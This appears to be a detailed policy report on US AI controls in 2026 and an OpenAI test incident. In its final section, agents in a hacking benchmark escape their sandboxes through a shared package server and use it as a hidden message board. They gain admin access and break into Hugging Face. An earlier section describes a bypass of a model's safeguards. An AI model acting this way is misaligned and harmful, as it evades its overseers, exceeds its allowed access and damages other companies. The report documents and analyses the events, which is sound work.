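# Trump's July 2026 remark that he was "looking at controls" on AI: the OpenAI incident behind it and what followed

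## What Trump said, and US policy on AI models up to spring 2026

On 29 July 2026, a reporter from the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked President Donald Trump in the Oval Office about a security incident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had got out of a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. "We're looking at controls," Trump answered. He immediately added that the United States was leading China, which he said had "virtually no controls", and that he did not want to restrict American developers to the point where "all of a sudden we come in second to China".

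Mitchell (2026), the Daily Signal's White House correspondent, gives the fullest account of Trump's answer in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*. Trump called AI "bigger than the internet ever was" and predicted that whoever wins with AI is "going to win". He said of the developers, "I know many of these people." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, was in the room while Trump took questions. Huang had spent the day before meeting officials and lawmakers, trying to calm their worries about Chinese competition and about open-source models, which anyone may use and modify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models* (2026).

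Other outlets printed the answer with small differences, one of which affects the meaning. Trump said "It's freewheeling a little bit" just after his sentence about China. In the BBC's report, which the Sri Lankan newspaper The Morning reprinted as *Trump considering AI controls after OpenAI hacking incidents* (2026), those words end the passage on China, so China seems to be the freewheeling party. In Mitchell's version, Trump continues, "so we have to be careful in both ways," which fits better if he meant the whole AI business, including American companies. It is unclear from the printed quotations whether he was criticizing a rival or making a small concession about OpenAI and its peers.

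Trump did not name a measure, an agency or a date. He also did not say whether the controls would be mandatory or voluntary, or whether they would cover unreleased models as well as products on the market. The last omission matters most because an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face, and a rule limited to products on the market might not have applied to it. A simple test for each control in force or under discussion in 2026 is therefore whether it would have applied to that break-in.

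### A change of tone, or work already under way

Much of the press reported the remark as a change. The BBC called it "a change of tone" for an administration that had taken a more hands-off approach. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) described him as floating "further controls", and linked the remark to a petition on slowing AI development signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. Fox Business ran Sinkewicz's *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (2026). The words "more", "further" and "tighter" are the journalists' and do not appear in Trump's quoted remarks. The agency report in The Jakarta Post, *Trump says he's looking at AI controls after OpenAI rogue agent* (2026), kept closer to what he said.

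When Trump said "we're looking at controls", he may simply have been describing what his staff were already doing. On 2 June he had signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to write a framework for testing powerful models before release, as Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) recounts. The reporter asked him the question three days before that deadline. The administration was rushing to finish the voluntary review process, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that same Wednesday to brief policymakers on his company's latest model.

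The administration's tone had also changed earlier than the BBC's wording suggests. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting new models before they reached the market. Later that month, The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot* already described the administration as having "changed its tune". In June, as Mitchell noted, the government blocked two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic on national security grounds, then restored access several weeks later.

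The caveat about China was not new either. On 21 May, when Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the June order, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, according to the Associated Press (2026). Both halves of the July answer therefore had precedents, which suggests that he was restating his existing position. This does not prove it, because the incident was serious and he may have meant the old words in a new way. A later measure that went beyond the June order, either by being mandatory for companies or by covering the testing of models as well as their release, would indicate that he meant something new.

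### Whether China has "virtually no controls"

This is false as a general statement about China. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies brought into force in August 2023, require a company whose service could sway public opinion to go through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers nearly every chatbot open to the Chinese public, and regulators had registered several hundred services by the end of 2025. Companies preparing to register test their models against banks of questions, and the national standard for those tests lists content that violates "core socialist values" as the first risk. Since September 2025, separate rules have required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a visible label for the user and a hidden one in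 the file's metadata.

No US federal law had a comparable requirement in July 2026. An American company could release a chatbot to the public without registering it with any federal agency.

But these rules mostly cover what the public sees. The 2023 measures expressly exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model escaped from a badly built test environment, the laboratory would not have broken any registration or labeling rule, although the ordinary law against computer intrusion would still apply, as it would in America. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI, but it is non-binding guidance. Most Chinese models are also open source, as the BBC noted, and registration in Beijing does little to control how people in other countries use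 the models they download.

Trump was close to right about China on the narrow matter the reporter had raised, but what he said of China was also true of the United States, which weakens his argument. He cited China's supposed freedom as a reason for caution about restricting American companies. Chinese companies, however, faced stricter rules than American ones on public services and, judging by the published rules, about equally few on internal tests.

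His remark also came at a tense time between the US and China. In an April White House memo cited by the BBC, Michael Kratsios, Trump's senior technology adviser, accused Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI technology. A week before the Oval Office exchange, Kratsios had repeated the charge against Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that had just released a powerful open model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions. The Chinese government has consistently rejected such accusations. To an administration with these concerns, any rule on American laboratories is a disadvantage in the race with China, and Trump raised that disadvantage before anyone asked him about it.

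### Agents, sandboxes and the kinds of control

In this report, an AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to produce answers, computer code or commands. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. A model that only answers questions cannot break into anything. A model becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it work through a task over many steps. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command without a person approving each move. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, was an early example. It has its own virtual computer and can book flights or make purchases online, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*.

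Before releasing a model, and often long before, developers run evaluations, which are tests of what it can do. Some measure mathematics or programming, but the ones relevant to the Hugging Face incident measure hacking. Testers give the model a target system and see whether it can find and exploit a flaw. They cannot learn much from asking it to describe an attack, so they let it carry one out inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment from which nothing it does should reach other systems. Testers sometimes remove a model's usual safeguards to see its full ability. The better the model is at hacking, the more the safety of the test depends on the sandbox, because if the sandbox fails, the model can attack real systems.

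"Controls" could mean several quite different things, and they take hold at different moments in the life of a model.

The mildest form of control is voluntary review, in which the government asks companies for early access to a model and examines it, but has no formal power to stop its release. The June order was of this type. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that officials had cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier version to 30, which Politico counted as a victory for the industry. Under licensing, a company may not release a model until the government permits it, much as a drug company may not sell a medicine before the regulator approves it. Licensing is much stricter, but both systems examine a model at about the same stage, as it nears public release. Either could therefore miss harm that an agent does during an internal test weeks or months earlier,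 unless the rules also say how companies must run their tests.

Export controls restrict what may leave the country. In AI they have mostly applied to chips, on the theory that a rival without advanced chips will train weaker models. The government can also use them to bargain. The administration halted sales of certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. In August, Trump confirmed that the two companies would give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. The Associated Press (2025) reported that he had wanted 20 percent. Export controls are relevant to the China half of Trump's answer, but not to an American model that breaks into another company's computers from an American test environment.

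Two more kinds of control, outside audits and a shutdown power, were before Congress within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security auditors, whom the Commerce Department would accredit. An audit of only the finished model could not have caught a faulty sandbox, but one that also covered the company's test systems quite possibly could have. The shutdown power, or kill switch, would let federal authorities order an AI system halted, but it works only once something has gone wrong and somebody in authority knows about it. The hacking ran from 9 to 13 July by Hugging Face's count, as Mitchell reported, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 21 July, according to TechCentral.ie.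 An order to shut the models down on the day the public learned of them would have come more than a week after the hacking ended.

### US policy from January 2025 to March 2026

When Trump returned to office, one federal rule required AI laboratories to give the government information about their work. It came from Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, somewhat more than any known model had used at the time. Biden's officials had defined the models they worried about partly by two dangerous abilities: finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

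That is close to what happened in July 2026, and the duty applied even to models in development that a company had not released. But it only required companies to report, so it would not have fixed a sandbox or prohibited a test. At best, it would have given officials OpenAI's earlier test results, and they could have asked how the company was containing a model with such abilities. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

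Three days later he signed an order of his own, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers to write a plan. Three of them delivered the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025: Kratsios; Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House "AI czar". Its several dozen policies were mostly meant to speed things up, with quicker permits for data centers and chip factories, more AI in government and the military, and exports of American AI to allies.

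The plan addressed AI safety, though the administration's rhetoric might have suggested it would not. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, was pleasantly surprised. Its newsletter highlighted proposals to develop AI evaluation, have the government assess national security risks in frontier models, fund research on controlling AI systems, and prepare federal agencies to respond to AI incidents. In a statement archived by The American Presidency Project, Anthropic also welcomed the plan's attention to safety testing and pressed for strong export controls.

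Much of this was relevant to July 2026, when an agency practiced in AI incidents would have had a role. But the proposals were instructions and suggestions to the government, and none required a developer to contain a model during testing or report an escape. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, tested models when their developers agreed.

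The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also criticized the plan for treating AI as a race that America would either win or lose. It called this "misleading—or at least underdeveloped", since the benefits of general technologies such as electricity have spread to many countries, whoever developed them first. A year later, Trump's answer in the Oval Office also assumed a race. On that view, every restriction has to be worth the added risk of losing. A rule about test environments seems much easier to justify if the benefits of AI do not depend on finishing first. The race view is more convincing in military matters than in economic ones, and the newsletter granted that there are reasons to want an American lead.

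For most of this period the administration's main dispute over AI rules was with the states. Senator Ted Cruz championed a moratorium on state AI laws in Congress, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. The Action Plan proposed a milder measure, withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" regulations, and said the federal government should not interfere with prudent ones. In his speech on the plan, Trump asked for a single federal standard that would supersede all the states' rules, according to *Trump said he considered breaking up Nvidia, signs 3 orders*, a report on Investing.com.

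On 11 December 2025 he went further and issued an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that passed them. The order relied on these measures because a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws.

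Some of the state laws at issue applied more closely to the Hugging Face incident than any federal policy did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report "critical safety incidents". The law therefore covers unreleased models, but it defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it includes a computer break-in that physically harmed nobody.

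In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the December order had called for. It recommended that Congress override burdensome state laws, with exceptions for matters such as the protection of children, and that states not regulate the development of AI at all. It also advised against creating a new federal regulator, recommending instead that existing agencies and industry-written standards govern AI. It did not include licensing or compulsory testing. If Congress had enacted the framework as written, California would have lost its rules on what happens inside AI laboratories, with no federal rules to replace them.

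## Executive Order 14409 and the releases held back, April to July 2026

Within two months of sending Congress its hands-off framework, the White House was considering a government review of new AI models. The main reason was a model that Anthropic announced in April and decided not to release.

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, through Project Glasswing. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic reported thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. One bug, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg was 16 years old. Mythos could also write the code needed to exploit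 a flaw, and it turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

On its page about the project, Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general programming ability. A model that can understand and modify complicated software can also find the weak points in that software. If that is right, any company that makes a model better at programming will also make it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to. Officials were soon worried about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well.

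Mythos was not the only cause. In early May the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cited one source who said this work had begun before Mythos appeared. Mythos probably expanded an existing concern about government systems to include everyone else's.

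The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk because Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By late April the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the designation, Axios reported. The dispute later made some observers suspicious of the government's motives.

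Officials disagreed about how far a review should go. Some wanted the government to see new models before the public did but have no power to stop them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said new models should go through a process and reach the public after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). That would have been licensing, which a draft White House order expressly ruled out two weeks later.

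### The draft that Trump put aside

Trump was scheduled to sign the draft on 21 May, with technology executives present. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

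David Sacks, who by then had left his post as AI czar, had telephoned the president to argue against the order. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), he called that morning without telling the officials who had prepared the ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the whole leaked draft, puts the conversation on the previous night and also mentions another explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) adds Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to those who lobbied against the order. These accounts are compatible.

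Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system would eventually become compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both teach law, took these drawbacks seriously. A laboratory that submits to a 90-day review releases its model later than one that does not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, and it was unclear whether the government's testers could keep up with that pace. Officials who help choose a model's first users can also favor some firms over others.

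Even so, Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a federal measure could be, and they argued that dropping it would not keep the government out. Officials would still get access to models through private contacts, on terms they set case by case. Frazier and Rozenshtein called this "opaque and essentially lawless", a phrase they took from Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. They also expected that a White House without a settled procedure would overreach under pressure. They published this on 26 May, and much of what they predicted happened in June, even though Trump had signed the order by then.

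But Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to require tests of advanced models. Chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross worked to revive the order, as WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* recounts. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped their case by telling officials that the models would only get more powerful. Trump approved a revised text after a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by telephone, and signed it privately the next day.

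The order also cleared the way for diplomacy with China. According to WIRED, Treasury Secretary Bessent had been waiting for the administration to settle its domestic policy before he explored a similar framework with Beijing. Trump, meanwhile, was citing competition with China as a reason to go easy on American companies.

### What the order sets up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is three pages long, and much of it concerns the government's own computers. It gave federal agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritize defending military, intelligence and civilian systems against attack. Section 3, the part that matters to AI companies, gave officials 60 days to build a review of new models.

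The review starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop it jointly, in consultation with the Commerce Department and White House advisers. Trump gave the director of the NSA the power to decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. The agency knows a great deal about hacking, but companies and the public cannot check a secret threshold, and developers learn only what officials consider appropriate to share about the assessments.

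A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model, including one still under development, meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners might be banks, utilities or software companies that could use the model to repair their own systems before attackers get a similar one.

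In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although WIRED and others described them as coming before public release. The government sees the model first, then the partners, then the public, with no set interval between the last two. A company that followed the whole procedure could therefore wait much longer than 30 days before a general launch.

The licensing clause applies only to section 3. It states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models, so an official could not cite section 3 as authority to block a release. Agencies keep any licensing powers they already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

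In section 4, Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main statute on computer intrusion generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally accessed a system, so it fits a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a bank much better than a laboratory whose model gets out of a sandbox.

#### Draft and final text compared

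The May draft and the signed order are almost identical, including the clause on licensing. One difference is the cut from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR. The other is that the draft had officials consult the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology directly, while the final text has them go through that official's superior, the Commerce Secretary. This gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal role in the process, and he was soon at the center of it.

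Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer", CyberScoop reported. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR who had been counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", since Trump then signed practically the same document. A comparison of the texts supports Cooksey, because the order kept every mechanism Sacks had objected to, including the secret threshold and the government's part in choosing early users. But the shorter period did help the companies. When laboratories release models every few weeks, a three-month review of one would still be running when the next was ready, and few would have volunteered.

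Critics outside the industry objected to the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Lennett reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the order was really voluntary and expected officials to use it to extend their control over AI.

#### Whether it would have applied in July

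The order is more relevant to the Hugging Face incident than most rules on releases would be, because a developer may ask about a model that is still under development. OpenAI could therefore have submitted the internal research model that did most of the hacking, and a model able to break into another company might well have passed a threshold based on hacking ability. But submission was voluntary, and section 3 does not cover how a developer isolates a model during its own tests. Officials were also still designing the review when the hacking took place.

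More fundamentally, the order was mostly concerned with spies and criminals who might get hold of a powerful model, but at Hugging Face the intruder was the model itself, during a test by its own developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress from 9 July, observes that federal policy had moved from AI safety (making models follow human values) toward AI security (protecting systems from attackers).

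A companion document of 5 June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, did address how AI systems behave. In it, Trump told the national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That instruction would not have applied to a private company's internal test.

#### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order gave the Treasury until 2 July to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies, to handle the thousands of software flaws that models like Mythos could find. Its job is to coordinate the scanning, because several teams may scan the same program; to confirm which flaws are real, because many reports turn out to be false alarms; and to decide which repairs should go out first, because software makers cannot repair everything at once.

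Frazier and Rozenshtein found it odd that the Treasury should run the clearinghouse when CISA exists for this kind of work, and guessed that the reason was Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos. The order provides no new funds, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any in its 2027 budget request. Anthropic promised on 30 June to take part. The clearinghouse could make a break-in by a person or an AI harder if it got the relevant flaw repaired in time, but it has no role in how laboratories contain their models.

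### The license demand against Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

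Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described this as the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

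#### The legal instrument

The letter was an export control known as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a license to export something. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

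Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is part of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared foreign military intelligence services might use the models. The Harvard essay describes as odd his use of a rule about a few countries to shut out the citizens of every country.

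The harder legal question is whether a person who uses a chatbot has received an export at all. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Users of Fable 5 see the model's answers, but not its source code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

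The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. It argues that a chatbot's answers should likewise not count as exports just because they can be used for distillation. The argument is strong for foreigners inside the United States. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, partly on related grounds, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

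#### What the government knew

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code.

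Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. The government published no technical findings in reply. The public evidence gave little reason to single out Fable 5 over its competitors. In Lutnick's defense, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and only the safeguards kept the public from Mythos's abilities. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a general way past such safeguards. An official who learned of a partial bypass three days after the launch could not know how far it went. That uncertainty would justify a short pause while testers investigated more easily than it would a worldwide license requirement.

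Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the reasoning. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them by the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when access could resume. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

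#### How the block ended

On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick's post on X that "a license is no longer required".

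Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. It promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for official research. It was already doing some of this. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a list of such steps. The June order describes this kind of early government access as voluntary, but Anthropic committed to it while its main product was off the market.

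In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The license requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could in theory affect work inside a laboratory. A similar letter about OpenAI's internal research model would have kept foreign staff away from it, but it would not have prevented the break-in, because American staff could have run the same hacking tests in the same sandbox. The Commerce Department would also have had to know about the model before it could send such a letter.

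### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, in three versions named Sol, Terra and Luna, and had been showing it to officials for about a month. The national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office then asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

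OpenAI launched a preview on 26 June for about 20 companies. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but could not say how the White House reached its decisions.

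This closely resembled the selection of trusted partners in the June order, five weeks before the framework for it was due. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's case. No law or order required OpenAI to agree. But it was deciding two weeks after Lutnick had shut down a competitor's product by letter, and that very likely influenced its decision.

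The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced that it would make all three versions generally available on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that the government and the leading companies were negotiating access to powerful models case by case.

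The White House objected to this account. An official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and said decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said the June order bars mandatory licensing.

The denial is legally correct for GPT-5.6, but as an account of what happened it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's concern that every relevant agency approve the model. The official also overstated what the June order says, because the clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. Until a week before the denial, Anthropic needed a license to let a foreigner use Fable 5, so the denial would then have been false as a general statement about AI companies.

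### Controls in use before the remark

When Trump said on 29 July that he was looking at controls, his administration had already used some severe ones. It had cut off users' access to a commercial product within hours, under threat of criminal penalties, and had reviewed another company's customer list. Neither the March legislative framework nor the June order contained anything as strong.

By that date, however, neither restriction was in force. Lutnick had withdrawn the license requirement four weeks before, and GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for almost three. The government still had a voluntary review that officials had not finished designing, and a power to demand licenses whose legal basis was in doubt. Trump could therefore truthfully say that he was still looking for controls, if he meant standing rules that companies could know in advance.

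The June controls were also aimed at a different danger. Officials worried about who might use a powerful model, so they restricted its distribution, first by nationality and then by customer. Developers could still test their unreleased models as they saw fit. GPT-5.6 was released to the public on 9 July, after weeks of attention from the White House and the Commerce Department. The hacking of Hugging Face began the same day, and an unreleased model carried out most of it.

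## What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The test behind the break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a security flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test to learn how good its models were at hacking and what safeguards they would need. It deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its products.

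Each agent was a separate copy of a model, working on one task in its own sandbox. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or one another. But agents often need standard software packages, so the sandboxes could reach an internal server that downloaded packages for them. Many sandboxes shared this server, which had an internet connection.

The test involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale that week, although the copies in the test had fewer safeguards than the commercial version. The other was the internal research model, which was a similar size. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

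### Warning signs in May and June

The trouble began in training, weeks before the test. On 8 May an agent got a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but it left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which needed a different missing file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet, partly with help from what they had read there.

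Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. In early July, the managers responsible for security incidents still had not recognized the significance of this.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff investigated, traced the activity to ExploitGym, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

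Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. It is the hardest to excuse because the responders had a largely correct diagnosis two weeks before the break-in and only had to decide whether to interrupt a test.

The public first heard about the earlier messages on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees spoke at Black Hat, a security conference. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the agents had worked together for months before the attack. That is a little misleading, because the earlier messages came from different agents working on different tasks, and OpenAI erased the first message board in early July. But OpenAI had trained the internal research model while that board existed, so the model may well have learned to pass messages then.

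The May escapes happened during training on ordinary tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, so a rule limited to tests of hacking ability would not have covered them. A duty to report sandbox escapes would have applied from 26 May, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

### From the outage to the break-in, 4 to 13 July

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package server and it went down. The next day responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which wiped the message board as a side effect. They also closed the flaw they knew about and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

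Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. That day they also set up new ways to leave messages on the rebuilt server. The main new message board started that night, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours.

On 9 July agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials publicly visible online and posted them on the board. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service, began on 11 July. The agents exploited security flaws, some previously unknown, and used exposed passwords and access keys. Within 13 hours of first running a command on a Hugging Face server, they had administrator-level access to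 several groups of the company's machines.

The intrusion began on 11 July, according to both OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf. Some press reports give 9 to 13 July as the dates of the hacking, probably because they include the preparation on other companies' services.

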